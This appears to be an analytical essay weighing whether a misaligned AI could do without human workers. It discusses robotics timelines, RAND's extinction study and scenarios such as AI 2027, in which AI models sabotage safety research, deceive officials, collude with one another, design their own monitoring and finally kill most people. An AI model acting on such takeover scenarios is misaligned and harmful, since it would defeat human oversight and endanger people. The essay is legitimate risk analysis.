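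Turchin's last stage assumes that an AI with enough weapons could kill every human. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND examined that assumption in their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer explains in *Scientific American* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

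The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The world's more than 12,000 warheads are too few to irradiate all its farmland, and even strikes on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave survivors, but the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100 per cent. Even then, some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

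The third case is climate change. Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis, though it was unsure what AI would contribute.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways. It would have to have extinction as its objective, gain control of key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and be able to operate without human support. Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

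Cotra's AIs need to outlive people because they have plans for afterwards, whereas the AI in RAND's disease scenario needs to work without people only until it has reached the last survivors. The requirement is less convincing for RAND's greenhouse gas scenario, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and an AI that had released enough of them would have little left to do. The report's minimum requirements for that case, as quoted by The Sociable, include large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective itself, but not surviving without people. In principle an AI could meet these requirements with human workers, if it could stop them and everyone else from realising what the gases were for.

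Critics of the study replied that an AI would not need to kill everyone to win. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of the world in a similar way could cause human extinction later, by any method and over any number of years. The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could destroy other Dutch cities. An AI would need an equally convincing threat before anyone surrendered to it.

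Still, the critics are right that an AI could take control long before humans went extinct. An AI that ruled the world would have to replace its power engineers before killing the last of them, but it could order people to build the replacements. It could then practise running the factories for decades, with no need to hide them. AI Impacts' point about detection would no longer help, because people could see what was happening but be unable to stop it.

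### An AI that does not mind being destroyed

An AI might accept its own destruction if another system carried on its work, but this would make little difference to the argument because the successor would need the same power stations and chip plants. A harder case for the argument is an AI whose goal does not require it or a successor to keep running, which AI Impacts compares to a person who commits murder-suicide. Someone who wanted everyone dead might give an AI that aim, and losing its servers afterwards would not count as a failure. Thompson's reasons for sparing people would not apply either, since an AI that wants nothing from human production loses nothing by ending it.

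An AI that did want to last might also kill everyone because it wrongly believed that its robots could replace the remaining technicians. It might then find a few years later that it could not make some essential part.

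## The view that physical work will hold AI back for decades

Timothy B. Lee thinks robots will be unable to replace the last technicians for a long time. In a debate with Cotra, he put the chance of a self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years. According to Cotra, he had said on Twitter that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. But he doubts that it would have enough robot bodies to use them.

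Lee expects that it will take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Subtracting that from his 50-year forecast leaves roughly 30 to 40 years to build the prototype. His forecast therefore depends more on how hard a good robot is to design than on how slowly factories expand, and an early design breakthrough would shorten it a great deal.

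### Robots that work but spread slowly

Lee's pessimism comes largely from his reporting. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship Technologies' delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. The robots worked, and making more of them seemed to need no new technology, so Lee wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a combination of the engineering work needed to make the robots more reliable, the labour of maintaining them, and thin profits.

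Starship's recent history is more mixed. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) reports 10 million deliveries and a fleet of more than 3,000 robots, and says each delivery costs $3 to $4 less than one by a human rider. Two months later, Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would leave American campuses to concentrate on groceries and hot food. It said its robots already made about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland. Campus deliveries have continued without Starship. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that Avride's 125 robots made nearly 235,000 deliveries at Ohio State University in one academic year. A simple robot can evidently win a large share of a small market, but Starship's robots have worked well for many years and its fleet still numbers only a few thousand.

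Driverless cars have taken even longer. Lee recalls that ten years ago the software of Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company, handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, remembers a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a German motorway. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and by 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Brooks thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of wide use to reshape the world economy, as domestic electricity and container shipping did.

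Cotra's reply is that driverless cars were held back mainly by their software, and that humanoid robots probably are too. A Waymo failure in San Francisco gives some support to both sides. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the junctions. The cars needed the most help when the infrastructure was failing, which is a bad sign for machines that would have to carry on without people. But they needed help with judgement, which better software could supply, and Waymo responded by changing the software. Brooks also describes workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open, which better software alone would not enable a car to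 do.

Brooks's examples also suggest that motive matters. He did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would scale up its Falcon 9 launches, whose cumulative total rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38 per cent a year. Germany launched 3,172 armed V-2 rockets in the last eight months of the Second World War in Europe. Lunch delivery never had that kind of urgency, but Cotra's forecast assumes that the AI industry does, because every additional chip it can make is worth a lot of money.

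### Bodies that wear out

Lee thinks the hardware of humanoid robots, as well as their software, is far from good enough. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades if someone feeds it. If software is the only obstacle, better software would immediately make existing humanoids useful, and manufacturers are already producing them by the thousand.

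During the debate, Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots were as capable as people and production was doubling every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee agreed that costs fall quite predictably once mass production begins, but said that repairs could still disrupt the trend. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, few businesses will want one, no matter how many the factory can make.

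An AI without people would not need to make a profit, but its robots would have to repair one another faster than they broke. Suppose each robot can work for 100 hours before it fails, and that fixing it, including making the spare parts, takes 20 hours of robot labour. A fifth of the robots' work then goes on repairs, which is sustainable. If each repair takes 100 hours, the robots can do nothing else, and if it takes longer, the fleet shrinks. The weekly breakdowns Lee describes would therefore make a robot economy unsustainable only if each repair also took a lot of labour.

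Some robots already last a long time. Brooks reports that a Sawyer, an upper-body robot made by his former company Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory shut it down, equivalent to about 17 years of 40-hour weeks. But a Sawyer has no legs to balance on, and Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The parts that wear out too soon seem to be the ones that would let a robot take over a person's job without changes to the workplace.

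Lee sees a small chance that self-sufficiency never happens, because metal and plastic may be the wrong materials. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. No conventional factory can make a part that heals the way a cut finger does. Lee adds that enough clever AIs would probably find an answer, though they might need decades to develop it. Cotra thinks AIs might first reach self-sufficiency this way, by designing small machines on biological principles instead of humanoid robots.

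### The last one per cent

Lee expects most automation to come from fixed arms and other specialised machines that still need a person nearby. Once such a machine does 95 to 99 per cent of a worker's former job, the owner has little reason to buy an expensive humanoid to do the rest.

The remaining human work is harder to eliminate because it is spread across many places. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. If an industry needs ore from a mine in Chile, it needs a person at that mine, even if the person is idle most of the day. This is why Lee thinks an AI would need millions of people, or perhaps hundreds of millions, while Cotra can imagine it needing only thousands.

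Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these leftover jobs together. She draws an analogy with mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with methods that were useless for anything else. Then companies trained language models on a wide variety of text, and the models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. If robots learn from an equally broad range of physical tasks, nobody will have to design a special machine for each crawl space. This is plausible, but a robot has to be physically present at each job, whereas a language model can take on a new task without any new equipment.

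Even if Lee is right, people would not be safe from an AI that used human workers. He accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing human labour, a decade or more before robots could do everything themselves, though he hopes people would refuse. He objects to takeover stories because he thinks an AI would struggle to make powerful weapons. In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he imagines a hostile AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. He argues that it would need a permit to build a large factory, that local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and that employees would work out what they were making. On an empty Pacific island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and small hidden workshops could produce only small arms. Lee concludes that people should keep AI away from weapons and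 key infrastructure. That would work only as long as governments and companies resisted the temptation to automate them.

### What a hand can feel

The most detailed argument for slow progress in robotics is about touch. Brooks made it in September 2025 in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which argues against training humanoids on videos of people using their hands. He has built humanoids since 1992, but his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and so competes with the firms he criticises.

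The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The four types differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force, and cameras don't record any of this touch, stretch or force information.

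Brooks illustrates the difference with two films from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. She does eventually light one, but she had learned the skill with normal fingers. The films show how much touch helps a person, but not whether a machine could learn the same task in another way.

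Brooks's main argument is that a company training robots on video alone is collecting the wrong data, and no quantity of it will be enough. Software learned to recognise speech and images, and to write, from recordings that people had made for other purposes. Engineers had already worked out how to compress a voice for the telephone while keeping everything a listener needs, and the cleaned-up signal was a good starting point for learning. People have no comparable tradition of recording touch, transmitting it and playing it back. Brooks also thinks the usual method teaches robots the wrong thing, namely which action to take in response to what their sensors detect at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

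The obvious objection is that experts once said much the same about language. Many believed that a machine could not use words well without experiencing the things the words referred to, and Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him. There is now some evidence that video alone can teach a robot more than he expected. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, with no touch data, before teaching it to control a robot hand with 22 joints. Each doubling of the video reduced the model's error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount, and the robot also performed better with more video. Its tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. But the robot's base and torso stayed still, and for most tasks the model first trained on 100 demonstrations by a person operating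 the robot remotely.

Other researchers have started to collect the data that Brooks said was missing. For *Spark-0* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues recorded 1,000 hours of people working in gloves with 460 sensing points per hand. They trained one model with the touch readings and another on the same recordings without them. Training with touch raised the success rate from 52.5 to 71.7 per cent in tests where the robot could only see, and from 44 to 52 per cent on a real robot that could also feel. For *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), Han, Peng and colleagues assembled 5,000 hours of data from gloves and robot hands. Their system converts the readings of different sensors into a common description of contact, and adding it to existing robot software raised success on 26 tasks by 14 to 26 percentage points. Adding raw touch readings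 instead gave at most about half that gain, as one would expect from Brooks's argument about preparing the signal.

These results support Brooks's view that touch matters, but they also suggest that the shortage of data he describes may be temporary. The gloves are still crude compared with a human hand. *Tactus* (2026), which describes a glove developed at Meta, says no earlier wearable device combined calibrated fingertip force with hand tracking that works when an object hides the fingers. *EgoTac* (2026) presents a model that estimates touch and force from ordinary first-person video, without gloves, so existing videos might substitute for some of the missing recordings. Brooks does not object to any of this work. When readers suggested other sensors, he replied that he was arguing only against relying on conventional cameras.

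Brooks's dates also support Lee less than his tone suggests. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, which would make Cotra's ten years very difficult. But his list of dated predictions also says dexterous hands will become generally available between 2030 and 2040, with "I hope!" beside the later date. He does call it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual jobs within decades, but whether they do depends on cost, safety and adoption as well as touch.

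A robot might not need hands as good as a person's if its surroundings were designed for simpler ones. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after someone had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. Brooks describes a similar change in warehouses, where shipping companies have already adopted soft packaging that suction cups can grip. An AI rebuilding industry for itself could make many more changes like these, though its first robots would have to work in plants designed for people.

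### If every chip worker vanished

Even robots with perfect hands would need to know how to do the work. Lee asks what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity would still have billions of capable hands and plenty of engineers from other industries. He thinks restarting the chip factories could quite possibly take them decades, because so much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that workers have it but have never written it down. For example, thousands of people in Taiwan know details like which settings prevent a certain fault in a particular machine.

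An AI whose processors wear out in five to seven years could not take decades to relearn the industry. It would have to finish relearning it before they failed, or know it already.

Cotra's first answer was that AIs would already have this knowledge. In Lee's scenario the workers vanish overnight, but she expected AIs to spend years beforehand learning their jobs through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because automating those jobs would be profitable. Lee replied that a chip company would save some salaries, but he questioned whether its fabs would run much faster without people. He supposed that fabs had already automated most routine tasks, and that the remaining workers were there to fix machines that break in the middle of the night. Cotra answered that building more fabs would be profitable, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Clara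 Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that American attempts to expand production suffer from a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable. He thought the shortage might be more of expertise than of workers, but said he did not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

If expertise is the bottleneck, companies have a strong reason to record it, and AI may be better suited to capturing expertise than to replacing manual labor. But that incentive weakens further up the supply chain. Collier pointed out that chip-making depends on many thousands of components, some from suppliers with much less to gain from training an AI.

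Cotra's second answer has to cover those cases. She expects AIs to become good enough at learning to take on an unfamiliar job by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving through trial and error. Her forecast depends on this ability more than on profit, because no company will have trained an AI for every odd job in the world economy. Trial and error is fast when mistakes show up immediately, but chipmaking can take more than a thousand steps, and an early mistake may not show up until someone tests the finished chip.

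### What would change their minds

Collier asked both debaters what they would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to know why robots lack good hands, and whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which mass production tends to reduce. If nobody could build one at any price, the delay could be much longer. She would track how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoids are produced each year. She would also watch whether general-purpose robots get better at coping with small surprises. If they didn't improve at all, she would lengthen her forecast for the robot route, but would change it less for AIs that invent a quite different technology.

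Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do and especially what they cost to buy and repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would persuade him he was wrong even if the robots were unimpressive, since buyers would presumably have found a use for them. If robotics advanced quickly but manufacturers made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still doing something essential.

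Cotra and Lee disagree about what automation by machines other than humanoids would show. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole supply chain for AI, recording which tasks people do at TSMC and in power stations, and then to see whether the human share falls. She would count automation by any kind of robot. Lee already expects specialised machines to take over most of the work, so a chip plant that cut its staff by 90% using fixed arms would fit his forecast as well as hers. He would want to know whether a humanoid could do the remaining workers' jobs.

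## The view that people will build the robot economy themselves

Cotra and Lee would both track how many humanoid robots manufacturers make, because they expect companies to build robots as soon as they are worth buying. If they are right, a misaligned AI might never need a secret industry. It would only have to stay trusted while businesses and governments openly built the mines, chip plants and robot factories, for profit or defence, and put AI in charge because it ran them better than people could.

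People would not bomb factories they had just paid for, so the AI would only need to hide its goals. But this argument depends on how people behave, especially whether they would give up control of the machines as well as the work.

### From coached workers to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, outlines how such an economy might develop. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once robots and AI can build more robots and AI without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to begin after AI has taken over much of the world's mental work, because offices produce far more records for AI to learn from than building sites, and because a company can copy a program millions of times at once but has to manufacture every robot.

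The first of their three stages is AI-directed human labour. The AI coaches individual workers, uses recordings of their work to improve whole factories, and coordinates people working on different parts of a large project. None of this needs better robots, so it could start as soon as the AI was clever enough. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold.

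| Change | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People who lose office jobs to AI take up physical work |

The three factors multiply to twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. Top firms owe some of their lead to better equipment, which advice through an earpiece can't provide. Doubling the manual workforce would take as many willing office workers as there are manual workers now, and most poor countries have far fewer. The new workers would also need tools and materials. A bakery that doubles its staff but not its ovens won't bake twice as much bread. But AI might coach people to do better than today's best workers. Even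 a threefold rise in output would be a huge change, and it could come before anyone had built a good robot hand.

In the second stage, robots gradually replace the coached workers until people do only the few jobs at which they still have a large advantage. Eventually robots do those jobs too. The machines can then reproduce as a group rather than individually. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, including more robots. Many of the early robots would be humanoid, but later factories could use whatever shapes worked best.

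The third stage is very small machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect designers to keep shrinking their machines because small things are generally quicker to build than large ones, much as bacteria multiply faster than big animals. Yudkowsky's microscopic factories would then arrive at the end of an industrial boom instead of replacing it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains how the second stage would differ from all earlier automation. Until now, a factory owner who kept buying machines would eventually run short of people to work with them, and each extra machine would add less output. If robots could do those people's jobs too, that limit would disappear. The result would be "an industrial base which grows itself" and could keep growing until it ran short of natural resources.

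MacAskill and Moorhouse think the main barriers are controlling the robots and making them cheaply. They compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect better AI to solve the control problem and mass production to make the robots cheap. Lee would add that the hardware wears out too quickly. Rapid wear could delay the robot economy for a long time, but people would still want one.

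### A scenario with dates

AI 2027, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, tells the whole process as a story. In autumn 2027, researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company.

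Agent-5 gains influence by being useful. By the end of 2027 senior officials talk to it for hours a day. It could plausibly stage a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it waits. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and promises to counter them within months. The leading Chinese AI, which has a secret understanding with Agent-5, makes the same argument in Beijing. The generals are uneasy about "taking humans out of the loop", but they do it.

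Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay and build factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Companies also convert existing factories to make robots, which then help build better factories. Some of the output goes to consumers and the armed forces, but most goes into further expansion. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

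Kokotajlo described the conversion in more detail in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He thinks a company with superintelligent AI would buy car factories or partner with their owners, because cars and robots probably need similar components and materials. It would make mining robots, construction robots, driverless vehicles and machine tools as well as humanoids. At first it would also hire millions of people, including some who knew nothing about construction, and have the AI tell them where to put each part. Kokotajlo expects the AI to learn to operate robots very quickly and thinks making enough of them would be harder, whereas Lee expects more of the delay to come from designing them.

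The historical model is the Second World War, when car makers switched to making planes and tanks, and it is good evidence that a frightened country can reorganise its factories within a few years. But the car makers were mostly producing weapons that engineers had already designed and tested, whereas a car plant converted to build robots would first need a design for a robot that works.

In 2029 the United States and China end their arms race by replacing both AIs with a new one that officially serves everybody but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. The zones spread around the world, and most people either live on a luxurious basic income or pretend to do their old jobs. The new AI waits unusually long before it acts, because each month of waiting makes it more certain to succeed. In mid-2030, when the robots need the land that people occupy, it kills almost everyone with biological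 weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

This AI satisfies Cotra's condition, since its robots can already do everything it needs by the time the people die. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues place the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, before the zones exist. Agent-5 gains power as an adviser, and the robots later make it safe for the AI to do without people. Someone who finds a million robots a month absurd therefore has a reason to doubt the 2030 extinction, but not the earlier takeover.

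That takeover depends on people trusting the AI far more than they should. The short summary on the AI 2027 website says that getting people to deploy the AI widely is not very difficult, because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". The full scenario adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. An adviser with that level of skill could plausibly win contracts and tax breaks, but it is harder to believe that it would end up in effective control of the American armed forces.

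### Revisions since 2025

By the time he spoke to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for superintelligence from 2027 to 2029, mostly because his team had improved its forecasting model. The team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the scenario. At 75 per cent, AI that could replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario. If the rest of the scenario slowed by the same factor, the first economic zones would move from mid-2028 to mid-2029, and the killing from mid-2030 to early 2032.

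That calculation assumes the robots would be late by the same proportion as the software, which nobody has tested. The team's comparison uses measures such as how much AI speeds up programming, so it provides no evidence about converting car factories. The team also now expects AI to improve somewhat more slowly once it automates its own research, because developers have to train new models before they can benefit from better methods.

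One of the scenario's misses is the prediction that China "wakes up" in mid-2026, meaning that the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority. Kokotajlo's team thinks it would have heard by now if this had happened. A slower AI race would give people longer to notice a disloyal AI and less reason to ignore the evidence.

The team has also clarified that its dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. The dates are therefore not evidence about whether governments would slow it down.

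### Why countries might not hold back

Carl Shulman argued in 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, that the difficulty rich countries have building houses and nuclear power stations doesn't show that they would regulate a robot economy almost out of existence. In his view, a country that rejects nuclear power gives up only somewhat cheaper and cleaner electricity. France accepted nuclear power but could not then supply the rest of the world, and no country lost the Cold War because it had too few civilian reactors. Shulman makes a similar argument about genetically modified crops.

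Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had no close substitute, so the major powers either built their own or relied on an ally that had them. Shulman thinks an automated economy would have some of the same military attraction and be worth far more money than nuclear power. If the United States banned robot factories, the United Arab Emirates might allow them and multiply its income a hundredfold. Other governments would see how much income they were giving up, and might also fear what the factories could produce for an army.

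MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that only a few countries would need to relax their rules. They think a country that waived its planning rules and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry, so strict rules elsewhere would matter less and less.

But a new industrial haven would need other countries' machinery and materials, such as ASML's lithography machines and quartz from Spruce Pine. Governments that control these supplies could delay a small country for years without needing every other country to join them. Delaying China or the United States would be much harder.

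Shulman has "reasonable hope" that rival states would avoid growing as fast as possible. At that speed, he says, a normal term of office would be like electing a British prime minister in 1800 and still having the same one today. He suggests that even keen supporters of growth might accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month. But each side would worry that the other was going faster, and people who cared about safety could cite that fear as a reason to speed up.

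The great powers could slow things down significantly if they agreed to limit each other's military advantage. Shulman thinks each would probably dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy being dominant, which leaves room for a bargain. He wants them to work out the terms and how to verify compliance in advance, because negotiating would be much harder once everyone could see that one side might win outright.

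### Handing over control

Rivalry explains why people would automate, but automating does not by itself mean losing control. Shareholders do not run the companies they own, but they can dismiss the chief executive. A government could likewise let AI run every factory in the country while keeping the ability to replace the AI. Shulman points out that an AI takeover is in no state's interest. Even a state seeking military advantage would gain nothing from an army it did not control.

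Rivalry could still lead a government to take the risk. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its AI is disloyal, and a 50 per cent chance that a rival will defeat it if it keeps people in charge. Suppose also that it considers defeat half as bad as an AI takeover, and that giving the AI control would remove the danger of defeat. Keeping people in charge is then as bad as a 25 per cent chance of takeover, so the government accepts the 10 per cent risk. If an agreement with the rival cut the chance of defeat to 10 per cent, keeping people in charge would be only as bad as a 5 per cent chance of takeover, and would be the better choice.

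Without such an agreement, the rival might make the same bet. If its AI also had a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, and the two risks were independent, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the AIs was disloyal.

The pressure to take people out of decisions is greatest where they decide too slowly. Shulman imagines 100 billion drones the size of insects or mice, far too many for each to have a human operator. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, governments program "red lines" into fleets of tens of millions of drones, which attack automatically when an enemy crosses one. Each attack crosses another red line, and the leaders struggle to reverse the escalation without looking weak. The resulting war kills almost everyone without any AI rebelling.

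A factory rarely has to respond in seconds, and a country loses very little if a manager takes an afternoon to approve a new production line. The argument from rivalry is therefore much stronger for weapons than for mines and power stations. But an AI that controlled the weapons could prevent people from taking back the factories, mines and power stations.

People could also lose control while appearing to keep it. Shulman expects companies to use AI for management as soon as it is good enough, since managers are expensive and their decisions affect profits. If the law required a human to make certain decisions, someone would approve whatever the AI recommended, much as chief executives and politicians already sign documents that their staff have written. The person could refuse, but might have no way of knowing which recommendations to refuse without relying on the AI.

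Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman take this further in the *Taxonomy*, with a story of an unintended extinction. In it, AI systems first advise human politicians, who practically promise to follow their advice. People come to regard robots as friends, and some countries give them legal rights. AIs then stand for office. By 2030 robots are earning and spending their own money, and people soon make up a minority of both consumers and voters. When solar panels become more profitable than crops, the machine economy covers the farmland with panels, and most of the remaining people starve.

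Commercial pressure alone would not produce this scenario, because somebody would also have to give the robots rights and votes. Robots that remain property can't vote, however many goods they produce. Countries could prevent robots from gaining rights and votes with a fairly simple law. Politicians who always follow their AI's advice would be harder to deal with, since they would not have to break any law or announce a change.

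### Keeping people in the system

Davidson and Hadshar accept that people may choose not to automate all physical labour. If humans stayed in every job, the number of workers would again limit production. Keeping them only in a few essential positions, such as the control rooms of the power stations that supply data centres, would reduce production less. On Mohseni's reasoning, an AI that could do little without those people would have more reason to cooperate with them.

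This would work only if the AI could not quickly replace the operators. If an available robot could do an operator's job, the operator would protect nobody, so the rule would have to restrict what robots could do as well as who was employed. The operators would also need reliable information, because they would have no reason to cut the power if their screens all showed that everything was fine. In AI 2027, OpenBrain officially monitors Agent-5 throughout, but Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system.

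Public opposition might have more effect. In the scenario, most Americans support negotiating with China when it offers concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues. A real president would have to think about the next election. Shulman says in the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours that political momentum for action would be much greater once there was clear evidence of what AI could do. By then, however, officials might already depend on AI for advice about whether to stop it. Voters might also want to continue if they thought a few more years of growth would cure the diseases that were killing their relatives.

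Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that leaders often want an agreement, but each side fears the other would cheat with a hidden data centre. He therefore wants more research into ways to check what AI chips are doing. He thinks it would be relatively easy to track where most of them are and whether they are switched on. It is harder to tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one, and harder still to do so without exposing a country's secrets.

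His team at the AI Futures Project has since written *AI 2040*, a scenario in which such an agreement works. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but people still automate most of the economy. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, output in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

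Kokotajlo's team evidently thinks that people could give up most of their work without giving up control. But people would lose one way of resisting a misaligned AI, because a strike by the remaining 8 per cent might not stop much. They would have to rely on being able to shut down the chips.

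## How many robots and workers an AI would need

How much a strike could stop depends on how many people the machines still need, which few writers have estimated. Their estimates range from a single robot to hundreds of millions of people, partly because some describe the industry that keeps AI running now and others describe the smallest base from which an AI could rebuild such an industry.

In their debate, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not object. They disagreed about how far that number could fall. Cotra can imagine a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots. Lee doubts that thousands could ever be enough, and thinks an AI would need tens of millions of people even in a society where they simply carried out its instructions. He added that robots' poor durability would matter less if an AI needed very few of them.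 An AI that needed only a thousand robots could use humanoids that broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them.

Cotra gave no calculation for her guess, but a crude check suggests it is reasonable. Data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. If the industries that support them also employed 1.5 per cent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, that would be about 50 million people. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because AI is only part of what data centres do and their share of the world's labour may differ from their share of its electricity.

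The share of today's workforce that serves data centres is also different from the minimum an AI would need. Data centres use a small fraction of the copper from any one mine, so a proportional count would assign them only a few of its miners. The mine would need more workers than that to operate, even if data centres were its only customer. But an AI that needed so little copper might not need a mine, because it could strip the metal from empty buildings.

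### Starting from one robot

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes the idea of living off the remains much further. He argues that an AI could rebuild from one chip with its own solar panel and one teleoperated robot, provided the robot could build more robots and collect more chips and panels. In his fuller scenario, everyone on Earth has died, and an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann has two robots. Each chip the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI. Ordinary houses contain usable processors, and Byrnes thinks data centres hold hundreds of millions more. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. The AI would take a long time to get a chip industry running, but with no people left, it would be under no time pressure.

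A sceptical reader replied that the robots and chips would fail within weeks or months without modern industry, and that the power grid would collapse within days. The reader added that an AI that had not automated the economy first might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because it would have few chips to run on and people had already used up the most accessible resources. Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his scenario did not use the grid and had solar panels, which can last 30 years. The reader then accepted that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, but slowly and painfully.

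That concession deals with electricity but not with wear on the processors. Byrnes says graphics processors can last for decades if they are kept cool and free of dust, whereas AI Impacts assumed five to seven years. The difference matters less for a small AI, because it would have an enormous stock of processors to draw on. If it ran 10,000 at a time and each lasted six years, it would use up only 100,000 in 60 years, although some of those in storage would also deteriorate.

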